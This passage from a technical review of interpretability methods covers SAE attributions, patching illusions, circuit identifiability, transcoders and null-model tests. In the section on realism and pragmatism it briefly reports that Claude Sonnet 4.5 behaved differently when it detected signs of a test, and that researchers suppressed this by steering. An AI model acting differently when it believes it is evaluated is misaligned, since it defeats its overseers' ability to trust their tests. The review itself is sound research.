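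Some researchers instead compare an edited reconstruction with an unedited one. In this linear example, that comparison also gives the right answer, a fall of 1. In a nonlinear network, it measures the feature's effect in a model that the reconstruction has already altered. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the error doesn't guarantee a natural activation, since the edited code may combine features that never occur together.

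### SHAP scores against measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked attributions over SAE features against interventions. They ran GPT-2 Small on sentences from movie reviews and took the code at the last token from an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict whether a review is positive, on these codes. One was a logistic regression on all the features, and the other was a small neural network on 116 features that the regression used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

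They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, and used the probes' weights as a baseline. Then they steered each of the 116 features at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these changes.

| Probe and score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
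|---|---|---|
| Regression: all three attribution methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Regression: weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network: size of weights | −0.01 | not applicable |

Only the four correlations above 0.25 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The three attribution methods give identical results for a linear probe. For the neural network, their correlations with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they identify the features GPT-2 uses.

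The test is harder for the attributions than it looks, because they explain the probe, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. If the probe relies on a feature that GPT-2 ignores, even a perfect explanation of the probe will fail the test. Guo and colleagues got much better results using gradients of the model's own output.

The near-zero correlations for direction may also have a simpler cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's score over 2,000 sentences. For the regression, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error. For example, a feature with a weight of 2, a mean of 0.51 in the scored sentences and a mean of 0.50 in the background scores 0.02, but a different background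 sample with a mean of 0.52 would make the score −0.02. The raw weights don't include this difference, and they predicted direction much better.

Xie and Al-Moubayed emphasise that, among features active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence predicted the direction of ablation effects better than averaged scores did. However, the correlations were only 0.14 for the regression and 0.09 for the neural network.

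Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways and tested whether the features with high scores were the ones whose activations had changed. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 when they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they deleted the only emotional word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

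The success with additions should be interpreted with some caution, because the averaged scores did exactly as well as the scores for individual sentences. Averaged scores are the same for every sentence, so they can't reflect what the new clause did in a particular one. The additions were identical apart from one word, so the same few features may have responded each time.

### Different codes for the same dictionary

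Ablation and patching depend on the code as well as the dictionary, and the encoder's code is only one option. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and recalculated the code's coefficients for each sample of artificial data, which brought them closer to the true ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that the same kind of change made no meaningful improvement because the dictionary's directions were wrong. Neither result gives a reason to treat the encoder's code as the correct one.

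Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, asked whether a different code changes the result of an intervention. They fixed the model, the dictionary and a small group of features, and recalculated the coefficients by non-negative least squares. This finds the non-negative coefficients with the lowest reconstruction error, using only the features that the encoder had switched on. From pairs of sentences with a singular and a plural subject, they built the patch

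patch = D_G (z_donor − z_recipient)

where D_G contains the directions of the chosen group. Adding the patch to the recipient's activation keeps its other features and its reconstruction error. They then checked whether the model switched from "is" to "are", or the reverse.

A new code can change the size of the patch as well as its direction, and a larger patch usually has a larger effect. To compare codes fairly, Zhang and colleagues first rescaled each new patch to match the strength of the encoder's patch. They could match either its length or how far it moved the model's next-word probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

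The test used 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B and a group of 12 features. The gap is the average difference in logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) between the new patch's effect and the encoder's. The encoder's patch had switched the answer in 175 cases.

| What they matched | Gap | Switches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the patch | 0.181 | 11 |
| Change in all next-word probabilities | 0.021 | 0 |
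| Change in probabilities, leaving out "is" and "are" | 0.029 | 2 |

Matching the patches by length would suggest that the new code sometimes changes the outcome, but matching them by output would show almost no difference. Matching by output has an advantage because it uses the model's response to the input being tested. That response includes the two answers, although leaving them out made little difference here.

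Output matching doesn't always leave the smallest gap. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", it left a gap of 0.047, while matching the patch's length separately at each token left a gap of 0.012.

Zhang and colleagues also designed codes so that the resulting patches pointed away from the encoder's. These codes reconstructed the activations at least as well as the encoder's code, within numerical tolerance, and their patches were the same length as the encoder's at every token. On 478 inputs for Gemma 2 9B, the average gap was 0.752, and in 77 cases one code's patch switched the answer while the other's did not. Output matching reduced these figures to 0.028 and 8. So even with one dictionary and equally good reconstruction, an ablation or patching result can depend on how we calculate the coefficients.

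A small gap means only that two codes lead to similar interventions. For example, with the dictionary {d₊, d₋}, the encoder and the recalculation could both return the code (1, 1) for the activation v. Their interventions would then match exactly, even if the network represented only v. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the encoder's code as a reference, not as a standard of faithfulness.

### Probes on features and on raw activations

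If an SAE finds the variables that a model uses, we might expect probes trained on its features to outperform probes trained on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two in settings where good features should help most: little data, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples, or test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

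Other researchers have reported better results for SAE classifiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some of these studies compared them with dense activations from the last token only. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the dense probe combine information from all the tokens, as the SAE probes did, the SAE probes' advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that this explains the whole disagreement.

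Even equal accuracy wouldn't show what the model uses. In the earlier example of a layer whose two neurons always have equal values, a dense probe could read the first neuron and an SAE probe could use one feature in the direction (1, 1). If the neurons encoded a review's sentiment, both probes would predict it perfectly, whether the later layers read the first neuron, the second or neither.

Retraining a probe can also hide damage. If we rotate every activation by 90°, a new probe trained on the rotated activations is just as accurate, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and receive the wrong input. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity even though each preserves a quantity that the other distorts.

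He then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra term that rewards reconstructions on which new linear probes make the same predictions as on the original activations. This reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% without increasing reconstruction error. But these SAEs did worse than ordinary ones when GPT-2 was run on the reconstructions in a task that requires identifying which of two people received something.

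### Four claims about a feature

Researchers often treat one kind of success as evidence for another. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, and they separate four claims and describe the evidence each needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Recovery: the SAE found the true features | Comparison with features that we know, usually in artificial data |
| Meaning: the description of a feature is right | Correct predictions on new text, including near misses that should not activate it |
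| Usefulness: the feature helps with a task | Better results than strong alternatives with the same information, and a check for side effects |
| Mechanism: the unmodified model uses the feature in the way described | Controlled edits that keep the reconstruction error, and tests of other possible routes |

How well a method recovers features from artificial data depends heavily on the settings. In one experiment by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 active and 23.4% when it kept 50. Success on artificial data shows that a method can work under those conditions, which may not hold in a language model.

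SAEs with more interpretable features are also not always more useful for steering a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on how well descriptions predicted its features' activations and on how well its features steered the model's writing. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.30. When they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved, but the correlation fell to about zero.

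Whether an SAE is useful depends as much on the alternative as on the SAE itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the difference between average raw activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

An SAE has a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which feature to look for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to predicting profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87% to 54%. This is good evidence that the features were useful and that removing them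 changed what the classifier relied on.

The correction is weaker evidence that each feature is a separate variable in the language model, since a different dictionary might have allowed the same correction. Even a controlled edit with the predicted effect doesn't establish the claim about mechanism, because the edit may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

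## Whether interventions and circuits single out one mechanism

Two explanations that predict the same outputs on the data may predict different outputs after we change a value inside the network. An intervention also directly tests whether the network uses a value, because changing a value that later layers don't use can't affect the output. Interventions should therefore distinguish between many explanations that accuracy and reconstruction error can't.

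Interventions can reveal things that correlations miss. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of two language models reading artificial sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Most features responded to at most one of these four concepts, but steering with a single feature generally affected several. They chose the features to steer by gradient attribution rather than correlation, so the two results may not describe the same features. Even so, the results show that an SAE whose features mostly respond to at most one concept can still fail to give separate control over each concept.

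### Scoring a circuit and an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to search for a mechanism. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for parts that might represent its variables.

The usual score for a circuit is its circuit error:

circuit error = (inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree) / (all inputs)

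Méloux and colleagues run the circuit with everything outside it removed. A circuit for XOR that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.5.

The usual score for an algorithm is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An interchange uses two inputs, a base and a source. It runs the base but gives one variable the value that it has on the source. Take Recipe 1 for XOR, (a or b) and not (a and b), with the base (0,1) and the source (1,1):

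1. On the source, "a and b" is 1.
2. On the base, "a or b" is 1 and "a and b" is 0, so the output is 1.
3. Replacing "a and b" on the base with 1 changes the output to 0.
4. In the network, we record the neurons that supposedly hold "a and b" while it runs on (1,1). We then run it on (0,1) with the recorded values in place and check whether the output is 0.

IIA is the share of base-source pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

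Suppose a network follows Recipe 1, with one neuron for each intermediate value. A researcher claims that it follows Recipe 2, (a and not b) or (b and not a), and that the "a or b" neuron holds "b and not a". For the base (0,1) and the source (1,0), the claim predicts an output of 0. But the neuron has the value 1 on both inputs, so the interchange changes nothing and the output stays at 1. Over all 16 pairs, the claim is right ten times, which gives an IIA of 0.625, compared with 1 for the correct explanation.

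### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for circuits with zero error, then for every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched their activations. Separately, for each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for every assignment of its variables to neurons with an IIA of 1, counting only the minimal ones.

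They then repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, trained on one logic gate each:

| Search | The XOR network | Median, 2 neurons per layer | Median, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits with 535.8 readings each on average, about 45,500 in all | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 mappings for two algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

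The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts for the repeated experiments are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because computing more gates leaves fewer spare neurons. Beyond four gates, the change was no longer significant. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training isn't the source of the problem.

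### Are these rival mechanisms?

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit. Half of them label one neuron "not both inputs are 1", and the other half label it "neither input is 1". The listed thresholds show that the neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The two labels use different cutoffs for counting the activation as 1, so each partly describes a neuron that registers how many inputs are 1.

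An interchange could distinguish between other readings. Call the two neurons that feed the output p and q. On one reading the output is "not p", and on another it is "q and not p". These differ only when p and q are both 0, which never happens on the four inputs. But p is 0 on (0,1) and q is 0 on (1,1), so we can run the network on (0,1) with q's activation from (1,1). The output should then be 1 if the first reading is right and 0 if the second is. The circuit-first search counted both readings because it checked labels only against ordinary activations. The total of 45,500 therefore overstates how many explanations would survive interventions.

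The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they all have a perfect IIA. Some mappings with perfect IIA are the same explanation with the labels reversed. In the network with the 24 readings, one successful formula used "a or b" and "not (a and b)", while another used "not (a or b)" and "a and b" in the same neurons. But each formula also allowed its "or" variable to be placed in either of two neurons, and those mappings do disagree about location. IIA changes one variable at a time, so changing several together might rule out more of the mappings.

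Evidence from networks with two inputs and one output doesn't transfer easily to language models. In such a small network, a label has to fit only four input combinations (plus noise). A label in a language model has to fit far more text, which should eliminate many candidates, but there are also vastly more components to choose from. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

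They took one step towards larger models by training a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons. The small final part contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of them can be joined to the whole of the earlier part, so the full network has at least that many. This shows that real images don't remove the ties, but the part they searched was still tiny and the task had only two answers.

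### The patching illusion

An interchange can also succeed in the wrong place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Let h be the activation on one input, h′ the activation on another, and v a direction of length 1. The patch gives h the same amount of v that h′ has:

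h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The patch can change the output only if its direction has different values on the two inputs and later layers use that direction. But these two properties can come from two unrelated components of the direction. Makelov and colleagues call the first component disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant, because it can affect the output but never varies on the data.

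Their example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
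| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the combined direction, v·h is 1/√2 and v·h′ is 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the hidden values. The difference comes entirely from h₁, but the patch also adds part of it to h₂, which affects the output. Judged by the output alone, this direction looks as good as h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to", where the correct next word is "Anna". Researchers had already found that attention heads (which move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. They had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP, which processes each token separately.

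The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. To check for the illusion, they removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest. The MLP has many disconnected directions because it turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

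The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, measured by the difference in logits, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. When a patch removed more than 100% of the preference, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
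| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, even though patching that part alone has no effect. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed.

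### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that the patches reveal facts about representations spread over many neurons, and that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h₃ in the copying network. Removing the part of h₃ that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of exactly 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, but in this network it removes the gap.

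The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here either, because the combined direction also gives 5. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so both candidates leave the same direction once we remove the parts that don't affect the output. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues are still right that even a direction that carries the signal will usually have a disconnected part, because activations need not vary only along directions that later layers read. We also can't reject the combined direction just because patching it creates an unnatural activation. The network never produces (3, 2, 1), but it never produces (1, 0, 5), the result of patching h₃, either, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would let the combined direction play the role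 of h₃. They think real models differ because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction switched only about 4% of answers, which they regard as finding nothing. Their own run of DAS gave similar results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. On this view, DAS worked correctly and gave evidence against the MLP. They add that the logit measure can mislead, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often send the same signal, so three components that each removed half of the preference would together switch the answer.

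In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model put one landmark in another's city. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair shows only that a patch can make the model give the other answer. To support a claim about a mechanism, the direction would have to work on facts outside its training data.

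The two groups broadly agree on the GPT-2 results but not on what a successful patch means. Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network. That is a fair claim about what the network can do, but the whole-MLP patch counts against it as a claim about what GPT-2 does with ordinary sentences. If the MLP normally passed on the position of the name, replacing its entire activation should have moved the answer towards the other name, but the answer moved slightly the other way.

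The remaining alternative is that the MLP contains two routes that both carry the position and cancel each other out, so that patching one direction disturbs the balance. Makelov and colleagues describe this as an equivalent view of the same mathematics, but they find it implausible because their results suggest that every MLP between two components that communicate a feature would need such a pair of routes.

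### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

DAS searches for linear directions, but the definition of an interchange doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under what they call reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how activations translate into the algorithm's variables. Without such a limit, even a perfect alignment is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

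A network with a single hidden value shows how this can happen. Let h = a + 2b, and let the output be 1 if h lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and 0 otherwise. This network computes XOR, but it has no separate parts for the intermediate values of either recipe. We can nevertheless write a table that assigns them to values of h:

| h | When it occurs | Recipe 1: (a or b, a and b) | Recipe 2: (a and not b, b and not a) | Output |
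|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | a = 0, b = 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | a = 1, b = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | never | (0, 1) | not used | 0 |
| 1.5 | never | not used | (1, 1) | 1 |

To perform an interchange, we look up the labels for the base and the source, replace one of the base's labels with the source's, and set h to a value listed for the result. For Recipe 2 with the base (0,1) and the source (1,0), replacing "b and not a" changes the base's labels from (0, 1) to (0, 0). We set h to 0, and the output is 0, as Recipe 2 predicts. Every other interchange also gives the predicted output, for both recipes, so both have an IIA of 1. The interchanges work because we chose each entry in the table to give the right output, including two values of h that never occur.

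If we require each variable to have its own direction, neither recipe fits this layer, because a single number has only one direction. This restriction makes it possible for the test to fail, so a high score becomes informative.

Searching only for linear mappings assumes that the network stores information linearly. If a layer stores the time of day as a position on a circle, the angle is not a linear function of the activation, and a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues argue that once we allow nonlinear mappings, we have no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Linear mappings also don't guarantee a unique answer. The combined direction in the copying network is linear, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings by assigning variables to separate groups of neurons.

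### A sparse replacement that computes something else

Researchers can also replace part of the network with something easier to read, such as a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation, so its features are meant to describe a computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, shows that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently.

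The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU units per input:

|xᵢ| = relu(xᵢ) + relu(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned these same units. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now also learned a feature of the form

p · relu(λ p·x − b)

which switches on at p and outputs p. It also altered the ordinary features for the three inputs so that they stayed off at p. The layer itself treats p like any other input.

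The sparsity penalty explains the change, because the ordinary solution needs three active features at p while the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the point's repetition frequency and the penalty's strength.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's output at p is right, because p·p is 3 and relu(3 − 2) is 1. But if the first three inputs are (0.9, 1, 1), the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). This is because each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the memorised feature's outputs depends on all three.

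Olah's remedy is to compare these dependencies directly using the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each of a layer's outputs responds to a small change in each input. Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's removed the memorised feature, although some remaining features were slightly off. However, a transcoder can learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition adds small responses that aren't worth copying.

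Olah also argues that replacing the computation one step at a time limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model. Each transcoder has a single nonlinear step to predict the model's true state at the next layer. The note compares this to sorting algorithms. Many produce the same sorted list, but two whose memory must match after every operation are probably the same algorithm.

This is a good argument against a transcoder using a completely different method over many layers. The argument is weaker within a layer, where the memorised point fits into a single step. It also applies only to inputs on which the states match, and in the example they match at p but not nearby. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and give its claims low confidence. The note shows that the failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens in language models.

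### Redundant routes under ablation

Patching can make an unused route look important, and ablation can make a used one look unnecessary. Take the earlier example of overdetermination, here called Copies, and two variations on it. All three networks copy an input X, which is 0 or 1:

- Copies: nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is "A or B".
- Backup: A copies X, B is 1 only if X is 1 and A is 0, and the output is "A or B".
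- Bypass: A and B copy X, but the output comes from a third node that also copies X.

When X is 1, interventions give these outputs:

| Intervention | Copies | Backup | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one node at a time makes A and B look unnecessary in all three networks. Removing both shows that the output depends on them in Copies and Backup. Holding B at its ordinary value stops it from compensating for the removal of A, which shows that Backup normally relies on A alone. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of such compensation, the "Hydra effect", in large language models.

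A large network has too many combinations of components to ablate them all, just as it can have too many groups of input features. Switching on a single node can take less compute. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1 in Copies and Backup but leaves it at 0 in Bypass. This is an interchange because it gives A the value it has when X is 1. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interchanges distinguish redundant routes better than ablations do.

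But an intervention that switches a node on can also activate a dormant route. In the Backup network, setting B to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, although B is 0 in every ordinary run. To say that a network uses a node, we therefore also need to know how the node behaves in ordinary runs. Only A varies with X in Backup, whereas both A and B do in Copies, which has two working routes.

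## Whether one correct explanation is required, and how to narrow the candidates

Researchers can use interventions to distinguish Copies from Backup, but they can't try every intervention on a large network, so several explanations may pass every test they have run. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for.

### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

A realist believes that a network runs one algorithm and that the researcher's job is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of realism. A good argument for realism comes from safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "ambitious" camp, represented by Leo Gao, which holds that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures such as deception. If two explanations fit a model and only one includes a route to deceptive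 answers, we need to know which is true.

For a pragmatist, an explanation only has to help us predict and control behaviour for a stated purpose. Barez and colleagues associate this approach with Neel Nanda and colleagues, and give the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers steered the model's activations to suppress this awareness and observed how the model then behaved. They could do this without a full account of how the model recognised tests.

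But pragmatists can't always ignore ties. The models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are equally useful as long as x₁ equals x₂, but that doesn't help us choose between them when we need a prediction for the input (1, 0).

A pluralist accepts several explanations because they serve different goals or simplify the network in different ways. For example, an engineer might want the network described in matrix products, while an auditor might want it described in logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trace this view to the philosophy of science, and suggest that people expect a single explanation partly because they like a coherent story and a definite conclusion. However, the pluralist's reasons don't justify accepting two explanations that have the same goal and level of detail but disagree about the steps.

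*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist position but tries to accommodate the other two camps. Researchers may choose their goal freely, but how well an explanation serves that goal is a matter of fact. A realist can accept this, because anyone who claims to have found the one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

### Equivalent descriptions and rival claims

Physicists use two descriptions of mechanics without asking which is true. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The Lagrangian description uses the position x and the velocity ẋ:

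L = ½mẋ² − ½kx², with the rule d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x

The rule gives mẍ = −kx. The Hamiltonian description uses the position and the momentum p:

H = p²/2m + ½kx², with the rules ẋ = p/m and ṗ = −kx

Combining the two rules gives mẍ = −kx again. The equation p = mẋ converts every state in one description into a state in the other. It also converts interventions, since a push that raises the velocity by 1 raises the momentum by m, so no experiment on the spring could favour either description.

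Some explanations of a network describe the same computation in different variables. Suppose a layer has two values, h₁ and h₂, and the output is 3h₁ + h₂. If we define s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, the output is 2s + d. Raising h₁ by 1 is the same intervention as raising both s and d by 1. The two descriptions conflict only if someone adds a further claim, such as that separate parts of the network write s and d.

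You can't work out either XOR recipe's intermediate values from the other's, so the two recipes are rival claims about a network. Recipe 1 has the same intermediate values on (0,1) and (1,0) but different ones on (0,0) and (1,1), while Recipe 2 does the reverse.

Rival circuits can be incompatible too. In Copies, the circuit with only node A and the circuit with only node B predict different outputs when we set A to 1. So before we treat two circuits as equivalent, we should look for a translation between them that covers interventions as well as ordinary inputs.

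### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that we treat an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when we ask certain questions. Researchers have to choose three things:

- the queries, which are the questions to answer and how much each one counts;
- the admissible explanations, such as circuits or linear probes;
- the measure of error, D.

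The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Many familiar scores are special cases. For example, if the queries are equally likely interchanges and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

In the Copies example, the input is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Each circuit fixes the nodes outside it at 0 and ignores interventions on them. The error is the share of wrong outputs.

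| Circuit | Error on ordinary runs | Average error over ordinary runs, runs with A set to 1, and runs with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| A | 0 | 0.17 |
| B | 0 | 0.17 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three explanations are equally accurate on ordinary runs, and the interventions break the tie. As long as some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can remove candidates from the tie but never add any.

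It also matters which explanations we allow. If we allowed only single-node circuits, the lowest possible error would be 0.17, so we would know that the allowed explanations were too simple. A and B would still be tied.

The framework does not stop researchers from choosing queries or candidates that favour the explanation they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and recommends that researchers report their choice, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding.

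### Four kinds of failure

The same work distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and they need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample or random seed, or researchers run many tests without correcting for it | Repeated runs, error bars, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits badly | Reporting the remaining error and allowing other kinds of explanation |
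| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More revealing interventions, or a justified restriction on the candidates |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and claim another, for example that a network computes something because a probe can read it | Comparison with null models, or a narrower claim |

A null model is a version of the network in which researchers have destroyed the mechanism they want to explain, like the random networks in the earlier checks of saliency maps and SAEs.

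The recommended report starts with the behaviour, the inputs and the three choices. It then gives the remaining error, the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and settings, and the results on null models. If several explanations fit the evidence, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. They should also state what kind of claim they are making and which alternatives they have not ruled out. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and studies of what users understand.

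### Sentiment in a random network

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many brain voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens, and tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant. This is unsurprising, since 100 tests at the 5% level produce five false positives on average. A standard correction for multiple testing should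 remove them.

A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, a subtler problem that such a correction would not remove. As in Heap and colleagues' experiments with SAEs, the random network still responds differently to different words, so the probe's success is not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

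p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers used 100 random networks in each of three experiments. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. Layers that didn't beat the random networks may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives random processing.

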